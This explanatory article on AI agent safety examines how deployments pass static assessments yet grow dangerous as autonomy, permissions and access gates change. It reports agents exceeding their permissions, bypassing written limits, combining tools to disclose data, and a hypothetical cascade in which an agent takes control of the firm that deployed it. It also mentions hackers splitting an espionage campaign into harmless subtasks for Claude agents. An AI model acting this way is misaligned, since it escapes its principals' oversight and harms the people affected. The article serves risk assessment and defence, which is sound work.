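# AI agent configurations that pass a safety assessment but become dangerous as autonomy and access grow

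## Agents, access gates and one-time safety assessments

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions towards a goal. It can send an email or place an order, whereas a plain chatbot would only draft the text. The harm a mistaken or misused agent can do depends on how independently it works and which outside systems it can reach, such as payment services, contracts, computing power and online platforms. A safety assessment examines one combination of autonomy and access at one time, and the combination then changes. Elsa Donnat, an independent researcher, named this problem "configuration drift" in a 2026 workshop paper. A configuration that looked safe when assessed can become dangerous through later changes, often small ones that different parties make for their own reasons.

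A wholesaler might buy an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the purchase order and drafts a payment. A bookkeeper checks every draft and sends the money herself through the bank's website, which the agent cannot log in to. Before launch, the firm's accountant tests this setup on 200 old invoices and adds five forgeries. The agent drafts payments for two of the forgeries, and the bookkeeper stops both. The accountant reasonably approves the setup.

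Over the next year, the owner notices that the drafts are nearly always right and tells the bookkeeper to check only payments above €1,000. The software vendor switches to a stronger model. A payment company starts offering accounts that agents can operate, and the owner opens one. Two suppliers begin accepting orders from agents. The agent can now pay a forged €900 invoice without the bookkeeper seeing it, and it can also commit the firm to purchases. Nobody has broken a rule or hidden anything. The accountant's approval is still on file, but it was for a setup in which the bookkeeper checked everything and the agent had no access to money.

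### Capability, autonomy and access

The wholesaler is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation that sets an agent's goal and the limits on its actions. Several parties can share this role, as when a software company chooses the model and its customer sets the goal. Capability is what the agent can do, such as reading a badly scanned invoice in Polish. Autonomy is how independently it performs functions such as planning, execution and learning. An agent that drafts a payment and waits for approval has less autonomy in execution than one that also sends it, even if both read invoices equally well.

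In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as something developers choose. They define it as how far an agent is designed to act without user involvement, and they grade it in five levels by the user's remaining role. To show that the level can vary independently, they give one agent the same research request at each level without changing its model, tools or working environment.

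| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work; the agent offers search queries, summaries and code |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for advice; the user can comment or pause it |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when something blocks it, or for sign-off on consequential actions |
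| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

A capable agent can score well on every benchmark and still have low autonomy because it must consult its user before each action. Autonomy can also be high when capability is limited, as with an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs all day in the background with nobody watching.

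Low autonomy offers limited protection, however. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that earns revenue unaided with a level 4 agent that fails to do so alone. They argue that the two carry similar risks if the level 4 agent lacks only a simple approval from the user. If the bookkeeper clicked "approve" without reading, the wholesaler would face much the same risk as if the agent had acted alone.

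Commercial products also tend to span several levels of autonomy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents from public documents and correspondence with developers. On the platforms businesses use to build their own agents, people configure the agent by hand, with the software assisting at level 1 or 2. The finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, triggered by a new email or a database change, with no human involved. Staufer and colleagues did not test the products' behaviour, so these ratings reflect what the documentation describes and do not show how closely a given customer supervises an agent.

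Access is separate from capability and autonomy. An access gate is a point where an outside institution or system admits, refuses or sets conditions on an agent. Financial companies had different gates in the autumn of 2026. JPMorgan Chase blocks outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them, as Hong reported in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026). According to Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, Citigroup lets customers give certain data services limited, read-only access, but outside agents may not log in or carry out transactions. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that Ant International introduced a business account through which agents can move money under set permissions. The same agent, with the same autonomy, could therefore do different things for customers of these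 three companies.

A configuration is the combination of the agent's autonomy settings, the principal's limits and the state of the access gates at a given time. On launch day, the wholesaler's configuration consisted of an agent that only drafted, a bookkeeper who reviewed every payment, and a bank that blocked agents. The wholesaler had no control over the bank's rule. A firm's configuration can therefore change when a bank or supplier changes its terms, even if the firm changes none of its own settings.

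The accountant's trial with the 200 invoices was a static assessment, meaning it tested the safety of one configuration at one time. Many assessments cover even less, because they examine a model apart from the setting in which a firm will use it. Staufer and colleagues found safety documents specific to the agent, rather than the model inside it, for only four of their 30 products. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a study of agents in small and medium-sized firms, found that the choice of model mattered far less than how the firm had set up the agent. Vendors' evaluations specify the task precisely, whereas a busy owner may describe it in a sentence.

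### Where the question came from

The idea of a boundary with gates grew out of work on economies of agents. In the Google DeepMind paper *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. Such an economy may be designed deliberately or emerge unplanned. Whether planned or not, it may be more or less permeable, depending on how much it and the human economy outside can affect each other. They think a completely sealed sandbox would be useless, since agents must at some point deal with people and ordinary businesses. In a fully permeable one that nobody planned, agents would just be participating in the existing economy.

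Tomašev and colleagues expect a large, accidental and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by default. They cite the 2010 "flash crash" as a warning. This was a sudden market collapse usually attributed to automated trading programs reacting to one another. A similar failure among agents could spill over into the human economy if the boundary between the agent and human economies were permeable enough. They regard permeability as the variable people can control, although it results from many separate choices and no single actor controls it.

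Donnat (2026), in *Governing AI Economic Agency*, argues that permeability is too general to act on. An agent economy might have free use of online platforms but no legal standing, and a single measure of openness would hide that difference. She therefore describes the boundary as a "membrane" with six gates: legal interfaces, financial infrastructure, digital infrastructure, physical infrastructure, access to scarce resources such as computing power, and the labour market. Institutions can open, close or attach conditions to each gate separately. Liberalising the membrane means opening gates or loosening their conditions. Donnat also divides autonomy into eight functions instead of using a single scale, and uses a formal model to connect the agent's settings to the gates.

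Donnat's main illustration is a trading agent at a financial start-up. At first it buys and sells only shares, within limits on position size. Under competitive pressure, management removes those limits and gives the agent access to derivatives platforms. Later, regulators allow automated entities to enter binding financial commitments, and clearinghouses, the institutions that stand between the two sides of a trade, accept positions directly from agents. Donnat argues that neither management's changes nor the institutions' would be alarming alone, but that together they let the agent create obligations that spread to firms which may not know they are dealing with an agent.

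Donnat draws the first of her four open problems from this case: configurations that "appear safe under static assessment may become dangerous under plausible trajectories" of rising autonomy or opening gates. A trajectory is the sequence of configurations a deployment passes through. She asks what formal method could identify safe trajectories and irreversible steps.

The paper is a sketch, as its format encourages, with fifteen pages before the references and no experiments. The *Program* of COINE, a workshop on norms and institutions among interacting agents, lists it as a "Blue Sky" contribution with a ten-minute slot. Under COINE's *Call for Papers*, at least two committee members review each submission, and the blue sky category follows that of AAMAS, a larger conference on autonomous agents. AAMAS's *Call for Blue Sky Ideas* for 2027 exempts such papers from the "result-oriented standards"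 of the main track. The trading case therefore makes the danger intelligible, and perhaps plausible, but does not measure how often deployments follow such a path or how far along it the trouble starts.

The phrase "configuration drift" is older than the problem Donnat applied it to. In *Configuration Drift* (2012), Morris used it for servers that grow increasingly different from one another as staff make manual changes and updates. He was unsure whether he had coined the term or picked it up, most likely from people at the software company Puppet Labs. A few months later, Fowler's *Phoenix Server* (2012) defined it as unrecorded ad hoc changes to a system's configuration. According to *Snowflakes as code*, the term has since come to mean a mismatch between the code that describes a company's infrastructure and the infrastructure actually running.

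All these versions have a correct baseline, and the remedy is to restore it by reapplying the intended settings or rebuilding the server from scratch. Donnat's problem is harder because nobody involved wants the old configuration back. The start-up's managers meant to remove the position limits and could have recorded that decision, and the regulators meant to change the law.

### Settings, behaviour and surroundings

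An agent can also become more dangerous while its configuration stays fixed, which is easy to confuse with the effect of a configuration change. Some variation between runs is random. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) reports seven runs of one unchanged financial research agent on the same 18 questions. The agent met between 105 and 123 of 149 criteria, a spread of twelve percentage points. It read the filing for the wrong fiscal period in six of the seven runs for Amazon, and in some but not all runs for three other companies. An assessor who tests an agent once before a change and once after it could easily mistake this random variation for an effect of the change.

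Authorisation drift, in which an agent exceeds its permissions even though they haven't changed, is a more worrying change in behaviour. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, give the example of an agent that has to draft a follow-up email. The contact record it already holds is enough, but it also queries private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft, without any attacker telling it to. Cao and colleagues built 648 such tasks, each with a permitted way to complete it and a tempting shortcut that exceeds the agent's permissions, and used them to test 13 language models.

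The models that completed at least 90% of the tasks crossed a limit in 43% to 61% of runs. This was seldom necessary, since at least one run succeeded without any violation for about 86% of the tasks analysed. Models that rarely crossed a limit also completed fewer tasks, so they may sometimes have stayed within limits only because they did not get very far. The tasks deliberately tempt the agent, and Cao and colleagues warn against using the rates to estimate how often violations occur in ordinary use. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for the same failing in systems of cooperating agents, also holds explicit permissions constant.

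Configuration drift is a change in the permissions themselves, the autonomy settings or the gates. When the wholesaler's agent pays the €900 forgery, it stays within every limit its principal has set, so a test for authorisation drift would detect nothing wrong. Widening permissions can even remove authorisation drift from the figures. If the company lets the email agent search the manager's mailbox, the same search no longer counts as a violation, although the agent now has more access.

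*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a versioned inventory of what an agent can access, remember and change. It defines "agentic authority drift", which overlaps with configuration drift, as a deployment-level change in what an agent is able or permitted to do. Its examples include a new tool that can write data, broader credentials, persistent memory and reduced approval requirements. Configuration drift also includes changes outside the deployment, such as a clearinghouse starting to accept agents' trades.

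Providers do not always announce changes to the models they host, according to *AI Assurance* (2026). It gives the hypothetical example of a travel assistant that puts non-stop flights first for months, as instructed, then sometimes ignores the instruction after an unannounced update. The travel company sees the assistant's behaviour change even though it has not touched the settings, while the provider knows that it has replaced a component. Whether anyone re-examines the agent may depend on which of them is responsible for noticing the change.

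An agent's surroundings can also change after an assessment, including the other parties it deals with, the prices it faces and the frauds in circulation. Tomašev and colleagues point out that each agent in a market can influence how the others behave, and that perhaps no participant can see the state of the whole market. They cite early research in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. A purchasing agent could therefore start losing money because its suppliers had bought better agents, even if its own model, permissions and gates stayed the same. Repeating the original test would not reveal this if the test still used last year's suppliers. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, recommends that developers check every update against both a fixed set of old requests and new ones that reflect changed conditions.

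## How autonomy and access together determine what an agent can do

Donnat describes a configuration with two lists of settings, one for the agent and one for the gates around it. The agent's list covers eight functions that the agent can perform with more or less independence. She writes this list as a vector, a = (a₁, …, a₈), with one value for each function. The examples of low and high autonomy below are hers.

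| Function | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Perception (gathering data) | Works from a fixed dataset or prompt | Searches the open internet and chooses what to monitor |
| Modelling (interpreting data) | Waits for a signal that a person has verified | Concludes from an ambiguous tweet that a company is insolvent |
| Planning | Follows a script that a person wrote | Turns "maximise profit" into a plan with many steps |
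| Decision-making (settling trade-offs) | Passes a choice between cost and speed to a person | Commits money to the option with the higher expected value |
| Execution | Drafts an email for a person to send | Trades and sends emails until the task is finished |
| Orchestration (directing other agents) | Routes tasks through a fixed workflow | Creates and manages its own sub-agents |
| Memory | Starts afresh each session | Decides what to record and retrieve |
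| Learning | Improves only when someone updates it from outside | Adjusts its own behaviour from live results |

The principal sets limits by choosing the AI system, connecting it to tools and deciding what it may do with them. Donnat first uses the letter a for the eight autonomy levels and later for the whole agent's side, including the principal's choices. Only the broader meaning fits the rest of her model, because a spending limit is not one of the eight functions.

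### Why a total score can mislead

A single scale, such as the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, cannot show which functions an agent performs independently. Donnat's trading agent is high on perception, modelling and planning, moderate on decision-making, execution and memory, and low on orchestration and learning. She gives no numbers, but if low counts as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3, the agent scores 17 out of 24, and that total does not show which functions are high.

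A second, hypothetical agent could also score 17 with low perception and modelling, moderate planning, decision-making and memory, and high execution, orchestration and learning. The trading agent might form an elaborate and mistaken view of the market, but it works alone and a person can still limit its trades. The second agent works from a narrow feed of data, but it can repeat an error through dozens of sub-agents before anyone approves its actions. It also keeps learning, so it may behave differently a month after it was tested. An assessor would need to examine the trading agent's reasoning closely, but checking whether anyone could stop the second agent would be more urgent than examining its reasoning.

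Some types of autonomy matter more in combination than separately. Donnat's example is an agent with high autonomy in both perception and orchestration, which can find an opportunity by itself and then create sub-agents to exploit it.

Other frameworks handle totals differently. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores up to twelve risk dimensions from 1 to 3 and averages them, but it also keeps the highest single score. This is sensible because an average can hide one high score. Eleven scores of 1 and one of 3 average less than 1.2. The highest score would still not reveal two moderate settings that are dangerous together. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) defines four numerical components of autonomy, including how independently an agent forms beliefs and how freely it starts unsupervised dealings with other agents. It also defines a weighted total, but two quite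 different agents can still have the same total.

### The six gates

Donnat's second list, m, records the state of each gate: open, closed or conditional.

| Gate | What it governs |
|---|---|
| Legal interfaces | Whether an agent's commitments bind, who owns what and who is liable |
| Financial infrastructure | Payments, bank accounts, trading platforms and credit |
| Digital infrastructure | Software interfaces, communications networks, platforms and data services |
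| Physical infrastructure | Operating in the physical world, from logistics networks to robots |
| Resource access | Scarce inputs, chiefly energy and computing power |
| Labour market | Offering services and taking on tasks alongside people |

The financial gate alone, as the banks' differing rules in 2026 illustrate, can be in several states at once for different customers.

Donnat considers the legal gate different in kind because the other five restrict activities that could happen anyway, whereas the legal gate establishes what counts as a contract, an owner or a participant in the economy. She concludes that it comes logically first, because without it the other gates would have nobody to regulate. That seems right for an agent acting in its own name, but most agents act in somebody else's. In her trading example, the legal gate is closed and the financial gate is partly open, but the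 agent can still trade because the firm is the legal participant and the agent uses the firm's access. A closed legal gate is therefore weaker protection than this ordering might suggest.

### Four sets of actions

To connect the two lists, Donnat defines four sets of actions. The wholesaler's invoice agent can illustrate them:

- **Theoretical actions** are everything the agent could do given its capabilities. The invoice agent could probably work out how to make a bank transfer on a website.
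- **Practicable actions** are those that its tools and the gates make feasible. The bank blocks agents, so the transfer is not practicable. If the firm has connected the agent to its email account, writing to a supplier is.
- **Authorised actions** are those that the principal's instructions, the gates' rules and the law allow. The owner might have told the agent to draft payments and never to write to suppliers.
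- **Actual actions** are what the agent tends to do in practice, given its goal and the pressures around it.

The sets fit together in one formula, where ⊆ means "lies within" and ∩ means "the actions common to both":

A_actual ⊆ A_pract(a, m) ∩ A_auth(a, m) ⊆ A_theor(a)

In words, the agent does only what is both practicable and authorised, and all such actions are within its capabilities. The letters in brackets show what each set depends on. The theoretical set depends only on the agent's side, since giving an agent access to a bank account does not make it more capable. The practicable and authorised sets depend on both sides. Permission has no effect without access. For example, if the owner authorised transfers but the bank still refused them, no money would move.

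IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore regulator, more simply separates autonomy from "action-space", the range of actions an agent can take. In its example, a software engineering agent with a small action-space and more autonomy can search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but it cannot change anything. With a large action-space and less autonomy, the agent can browse the web and modify files, but a person approves each step or the agent follows a fixed procedure. IMDA defines action-space by the agent's tools and its permissions on them, so the term combines the practicable and authorised actions that Donnat separates. Her distinction is useful, but her formula has a problem.

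### Limits that block and rules that forbid

The formula conflicts with the text that introduces it. Donnat writes that agents "retain the capacity to act outside" their norms, which makes enforcement a design problem. But the formula places all of an agent's actual actions inside the authorised set, so the agent never breaks a norm and there is nothing to enforce. The formula would fit the text if it described an obedient agent, or what good enforcement ought to achieve. Donnat proposes neither reading, and she defines the actual set by what the agent tends to do.

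The research Donnat builds on treats violations as possible. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) describes norms as soft constraints and lets agents decide whether to follow them. It also quotes an older complaint that designers often rule out illegal behaviour by definition and so never specify what should happen when it occurs, a complaint that could also be made about Donnat's formula.

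*Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, by Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, distinguishes two ways of putting a norm into effect. Regimentation makes a violation impossible, while enforcement leaves it possible and adds checks and penalties. Chess software, for example, does not let a player move a rook like a bishop, whereas at a live contest a referee has to notice the move and order the player to take it back. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) treats regimentation as closing off some of the paths a system could otherwise follow. In Donnat's terms, regimentation removes an action from the practicable set, while a rule backed by penalties removes it only from the authorised set.

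If only the practicable set binds, the formula becomes:

A_actual ⊆ A_pract(a, m) ⊆ A_theor(a)

The authorised set separates an agent's compliant actions from its violations. Rules matter because agents often follow them and because nobody can identify a violation without one. But an unenforced rule cannot guarantee a limit on the worst outcome. The invoice agent in the example above can write to suppliers even if its owner has told it not to. An assessor therefore has to ask what would physically or technically prevent the agent from exceeding each limit.

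The evidence favours the weaker formula. In tests by Cao and colleagues, the most successful models often exceeded their permissions, though the tasks were designed to tempt them to do so. FINRA's *GenAI*, guidance from the regulator of US brokerage firms, warns that agents may act beyond the scope and authority their users intended. IMDA lists unauthorised actions among the main risks of agents. For OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, it recommends enforcing human approval through the surrounding system where possible, because the agent may bypass or "forget" a limit in its written instructions.

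A trading error at Citigroup shows how much the type of limit matters, although a person made the mistake. On 2 May 2022 a trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but accidentally created a $444 billion order. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

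The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* records that the order set off 711 alerts, of which only 65 were hard blocks. The trader could dismiss the other 646 without reading them all, and no hard block applied to the order's total value. The case is not evidence of how agents behave, but anyone who had counted each alert as a barrier would have been wrong about roughly nine in ten of them.

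### The trading agent

In Donnat's trading example, the start-up's agent monitors live prices, news and social media, forms its own view and devises strategies without human input. It cannot create sub-agents, and its model does not learn from its trades. Management connects it only to share-trading platforms, limits its positions and total exposure, and requires it to refer trades above a threshold to a person. The trading platform also enforces its own limits. The resource gate is open, but the legal gate is closed, so the firm bears all liability. The set-up is realistic. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that the broker offered its roughly 29 million customers agents with separate accounts, adjustable trading limits and optional confirmation of each trade.

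Donnat considers this starting point containable because the firm and the platform restrict the agent independently. The agent can reason about derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, but it cannot trade them because management has not connected it to a derivatives platform and the gates do not admit it. These restrictions limit the agent's practicable actions, but Donnat describes the position limits as authorisation rules. She does not specify whether any software would stop an order that exceeded them.

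Management then removes the position limits and the duty to refer large trades. It also connects the agent to derivatives platforms, reasoning that its analytical skill is wasted on shares. Donnat argues that the gates still contain the systemic risk, the risk of harm spreading through the financial system. People at the firm must sign for derivatives positions, and the financial gate may impose its own requirements for clearing and margin (money a trader deposits to cover possible losses). But the start-up itself could already lose far more than before. If the people who sign approved every position without reading it, much of the remaining protection would disappear even before any law changed.

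Institutional changes then allow agents to make binding commitments through special legal vehicles and to deal directly with clearinghouses. The start-up plays no part in these changes, and they do not alter the agent's capabilities. On their own, they would have left the original agent on its share platforms, within whatever limits management actually enforced.

After both sets of changes, the agent can find an opportunity, enter a binding commitment and manage the relationship faster than a person can follow. Donnat considers the spread of such commitments to unsuspecting firms a new category of risk, which neither set of changes would have created alone. Each party can defend its decision, since the firm made its choice while the law still prevented agents from making binding commitments, and regulators may have been thinking of more tightly controlled agents.

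### A numerical version

Some invented figures make the mechanism easier to see. Suppose the firm limits the agent's exposure, the amount it has at stake in the market, to $2 million, and the platform limits it to $5 million. If both limits block excess orders, the lower one decides the outcome:

exposure = the lower of the firm's limit and the platform's limit

The agent can therefore have at most $2 million at stake. Suppose the firm removes its limit, the platform raises its limit to $500 million, or both happen. The last column shows what happens if the firm's limit is only an instruction that the agent can break.

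| Change | Maximum exposure if the firm's limit blocks orders | Maximum exposure if the firm's limit is only an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $5 million |
| The firm removes its limit | $5 million | $5 million |
| The platform raises its limit to $500 million | $2 million | $500 million |
| Both | $500 million | $500 million |

In the middle column, the firm's change alone adds $3 million to the starting figure, and the platform's alone adds nothing. Testing each change separately and adding the effects would predict a maximum of $5 million. The actual maximum with both changes is a hundred times higher, because each limit had reduced the effect of loosening the other.

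This mistake is easy to make when each party assesses only its own change. The firm tests its agent on the current platform, and the platform's operator considers the agents its customers currently use. Both assessments can be accurate when they are made, but neither covers the two changes together. A new assessment after the second change would find the problem, provided someone knew that change had happened.

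The order of the changes affects who can notice the increase in exposure. If the firm acts first, maximum exposure rises from $2 million to $5 million, then to $500 million when the platform acts, without any further action by the firm. If the platform acts first, exposure stays at $2 million until the firm removes its limit, then jumps to $500 million. The firm might well regard that removal as minor, especially if it remembers a test in which removing the limit added only $3 million.

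The last column is more worrying because the firm believes it has a $2 million limit, but the real ceiling was $5 million from the start. When the platform raises its limit, the ceiling rises to $500 million even though the firm hasn't loosened any controls. A test in which the agent happened to obey its instruction would have recorded $2 million each time.

The figures measure exposure, which is the amount at stake, not the expected loss or the probability of a mistake. They also leave out the change Donnat considers most important, the agent's new ability to bind other parties.

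### The accumulation cascade

Donnat's second example is a deliberately extreme stress test. A publicly traded firm gives an agent a profit target and high autonomy in planning, orchestration, execution and learning. The resource, financial and legal gates are all unrestricted. The agent buys computing power and creates sub-agents, which earn more than the firm expected. It uses the revenue to obtain credit and buy shares. Eventually it takes out a loan, acquires a majority stake in the firm that deployed it and gains control over the people who set its goal.

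Donnat uses the scenario to test whether the model can identify a point at which to break the chain, not to forecast events. She assumes away the disclosure thresholds and regulatory reviews that would now trigger intervention well before anyone reached majority control. To break the chain, she proposes restricting credit and share purchases for any agent that can create sub-agents. Closing the legal gate or limiting computing power would presumably work too, but Donnat constructed this chain herself, and finding a weak link in a known chain is much easier than discovering a chain nobody has thought of.

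The cascade also shows that the formula is incomplete. In the trading example, people and institutions change the configuration and the agent acts within it, but in the cascade the agent's own actions change the configuration, because buying the firm gives it influence over its goal and limits. The formula relates a and m at one moment and has no term for this feedback. It also doesn't include how hard a change is to reverse, so it cannot by itself distinguish a safe trajectory from one that leads to an irreversible state. Donnat leaves that as an open problem.

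### What the model does not measure

Donnat acknowledges that the model covers one agent facing one membrane. In the invented figures above, a hundred start-ups that each kept to a $5 million limit could together hold $500 million of the same position. Nobody would have loosened any restrictions, and an assessment of any one agent would find it within its limit.

Her autonomy levels are also qualitative. She does not define where moderate execution becomes high, so two careful assessors could rate the same agent differently. Without a measure of distance, nobody can calculate how close a configuration is to a dangerous one. She accepts that how to turn the levels into verifiable conditions remains unsolved, which also affects her example rules for agents' access at four of the six gates.

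The weakest step in the argument may be the one from action to risk. Donnat reasons that a broader and less constrained set of actual actions gives an agent more ways to concentrate resources, create dependencies or cause effects its principal did not intend. This is plausible, but she does not test it, and the number of available actions is a poor guide to their danger. An agent that can only sign a loan agreement has fewer options than one that can rename a thousand files, but it could do more harm.

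*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) instead ranks economic actions by risk exposure, from small pre-approved tasks, through contracts and delegation to sub-agents, up to self-modification, with a budget cap at each step. IMDA separates the severity of a possible harm from its likelihood. It relates severity to factors such as access to sensitive data and whether someone can reverse an action, and likelihood to autonomy and task complexity. Some additional actions reduce risk. The trading agent would probably be safer if it could also cancel a mistaken order or ask a person for help.

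## Why permissions that are safe separately can be unsafe together

The start-up's trading agent became most dangerous only after both the firm and outside institutions had loosened their limits. Simple yes-or-no permissions can combine in the same way. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden capability together even if neither can reach it alone. "Non-compositional" means that a system made of safe parts is not guaranteed to be safe.

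The proof uses only three capabilities and one rule, under which two harmless capabilities together enable a forbidden one. An agent with only one of the harmless capabilities cannot gain the forbidden one, but two agents with one each can gain it by pooling them. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000), for example, examines networks in which each computer has been approved individually but an opponent can still pass data through the network improperly. Spera contributes a model of the problem for AI agents, and an assessor can use it to calculate which capabilities are reachable.

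### Rules with several preconditions

Spera uses "capability" to mean any function that a model, tool, service or person contributes. A capability hypergraph is a set of capabilities and rules of the form S → T, which means that once every capability in S is present, every capability in T becomes available. An arrow in a hypergraph can start from several points at once, so it can show that two capabilities are both necessary. An ordinary graph can't show this directly because each of its arrows starts from a single point.

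The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything reachable from A by applying the rules repeatedly until nothing new appears. If F is the set of forbidden capabilities, A is safe when its closure contains none of them:

cl(A) ∩ F = ∅

When a rule has several preconditions, agents may together reach something that none of them could reach alone, so testing them separately is not enough. Separate tests would be enough if every rule had only one precondition, because anything the agents could reach together would already be reachable by one of them.

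Suppose a company has a service agent that can read customer records (R) and a marketing agent that can send email to outside addresses (E). The IT department then gives both agents a shared workspace (W), where each can read what the other writes. The company forbids disclosure of customer records to outsiders (D). Two rules describe how disclosure could happen, with C standing for customer data that the marketing agent can read:

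{R, W} → {C}

{C, E} → {D}

Before the workspace exists, the company has R and E. The first rule requires W and the second requires C, so neither applies and the closure is {R, E}. Adding the workspace gives {R, E, W}. R and W now produce C. C and E then produce D, so disclosure is reachable.

| Permissions | What becomes reachable | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Records and email | Nothing new | Safe, but adding the workspace would make it unsafe |
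| Records and workspace | Customer data in the workspace | Safe, but adding outside email would make it unsafe |
| Email and workspace | Nothing new | Safe, but adding access to records would make it unsafe |
| All three | Customer data in the workspace, then disclosure | Unsafe |

Any two of the three permissions become dangerous only when the third is added. By adding the workspace, the IT department makes disclosure possible without giving either agent a new database or a new way to send messages. If the workspace had come first, the last addition might have been the outside email requested by the marketing department, and that request would have seemed just as ordinary.

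Testing every pair would also miss failures that appear only when three components are combined. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) found such failures in agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and memory. Each component and each pair was safe, but all three together produced unsafe behaviour.

A single agent can also combine permissions dangerously. *ChainCaps* describes an agent that reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address. The agent passes the permission check for every tool but still discloses confidential information.

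People can exploit the same weakness deliberately. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers used Anthropic's model Claude to split the work into subtasks that looked harmless, and other Claude agents then carried them out.

### Finding configurations close to danger

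A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe combination that becomes safe if any one of its members is removed. Among the permissions the company can grant, {R, E, W} is the only such set. Spera proves that a larger combination is unsafe exactly when it contains a minimal unsafe set. A safe configuration that contains all but one member of such a set therefore becomes unsafe when the missing permission is added. Unrelated permissions make no difference, so a company with R, E and a tool for booking meeting rooms is still one permission away from disclosure.

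Spera also defines a "near-miss frontier", which lists capabilities that would unlock a rule without making anything forbidden reachable. Despite its name, it excludes the dangerous additions. When the company has only R, the frontier contains the workspace, but once the company also has E, the frontier is empty because adding the workspace would be unsafe. An assessor who took the empty frontier as a sign of safety would overlook that danger.

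### When a safe end point covers the whole trajectory

Removing capabilities from a safe set keeps it safe, because the same rules applied to fewer capabilities can't reach anything new. This property is called downward closure. In symbols, if A ⊆ B, then cl(A) ⊆ cl(B), so if cl(B) contains nothing forbidden, neither does cl(A).

Suppose a company plans to add ten permissions over a year but does not yet know the order. There are 1,024 possible combinations, including the starting point and the end point. If the company only adds permissions and the rules stay fixed, a safe end point means every combination is safe, which could save an assessor a great deal of work. If the end point is unsafe, the assessor still does not know when the danger began.

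Removing a safeguard breaks this guarantee. Suppose the company installs a filter that stops customer data from leaving by email. The agents can then have R, E and W safely, but removing the filter makes disclosure reachable again, so a safe set becomes unsafe by losing a member. Spera's rules can only require things to be present, so they cannot directly express that disclosure depends on the filter being absent.

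An assessor can work around this by treating unfiltered email as a capability, U, and changing the second rule to {C, E, U} → {D}. Turning off the filter now adds U, so downward closure holds again. But installing a filter removes U, so the trajectory no longer consists only of additions. If the company gives its agents all three permissions in January and installs the filter in July, an assessor who tests the configuration in August will find it safe and won't learn from the test that disclosure was possible from January to July.

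The guarantee can also fail when an agent learns a new way to combine its tools. Suppose the company never installs the workspace, but both agents already use a shared calendar. After a model update, the service agent works out that it can put customer data in calendar invitations, which the marketing agent reads. Reading records and using the calendar together now produce C, and disclosure becomes reachable without any change in permissions. If an assessor tested the planned end point before the update, that test relied on rules that no longer describe the agents.

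Retesting with the updated rules could restore the guarantee. If the final configuration is safe under the larger set of rules, every earlier configuration with fewer permissions and fewer rules was safe too.

Spera gives a quick way to check a new rule. If any of the rule's preconditions is unreachable, the current closure stays the same. Otherwise, the assessor adds the rule's results and computes what else follows. A rule that has no effect now can still matter later. If the company had no shared calendar when the agent learned the trick, the current configuration would remain safe, but adding a calendar would become dangerous. A list of minimal unsafe sets made before the agent learned the trick would not include that combination.

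### What a computer can check quickly

Computing one closure is fast. With n capabilities and m rules, each with at most k preconditions, the work grows in proportion to n + mk. For 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules with up to four preconditions each, that is on the order of 21,000 basic steps.

Checking whether a given combination is a minimal unsafe set is also manageable. An assessor can compute the closure of the whole combination, then repeat the calculation with each member left out, which takes eleven closure calculations for a combination of ten permissions. Spera mistakenly classifies this task as coNP-complete, a category of problems for which nobody knows a generally fast method.

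Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can be much harder because there may be so many. If a forbidden action has 20 preconditions, and either of two permissions can satisfy each one, the 40 permissions contain 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, minimal unsafe sets. Finding the smallest unsafe set can also be difficult, since no known method is fast in every case.

The three-capability example contradicts Spera's claim that each capability adds less as the set grows. Adding the first harmless capability gives the agent only that capability, but adding the second gives it both the second and the forbidden one. An assessor therefore cannot assume that a permission that added little in one configuration will add little in a larger one.

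*Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) shows that the model is equivalent to the simplest form of Datalog, an established language for drawing conclusions from a database. Each capability becomes a fact, each rule becomes an if-then statement, and the closure becomes everything that follows from the facts. The translation works in both directions and preserves which sets are safe. The result about two agents becomes one rule, "if p and q, then r". A database containing only p or only q does not imply r, but the merged database does.

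This equivalence lets assessors use existing Datalog methods to update the results after a small change without starting again, and to trace which facts led to a conclusion. In one of Spera's examples, a telecommunications company's billing agent and payment agent are each safe alone, but together they reach a capability forbidden under the payment card industry's security standard. Assessors can trace the result to the two capabilities responsible.

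### Can a right ever leak?

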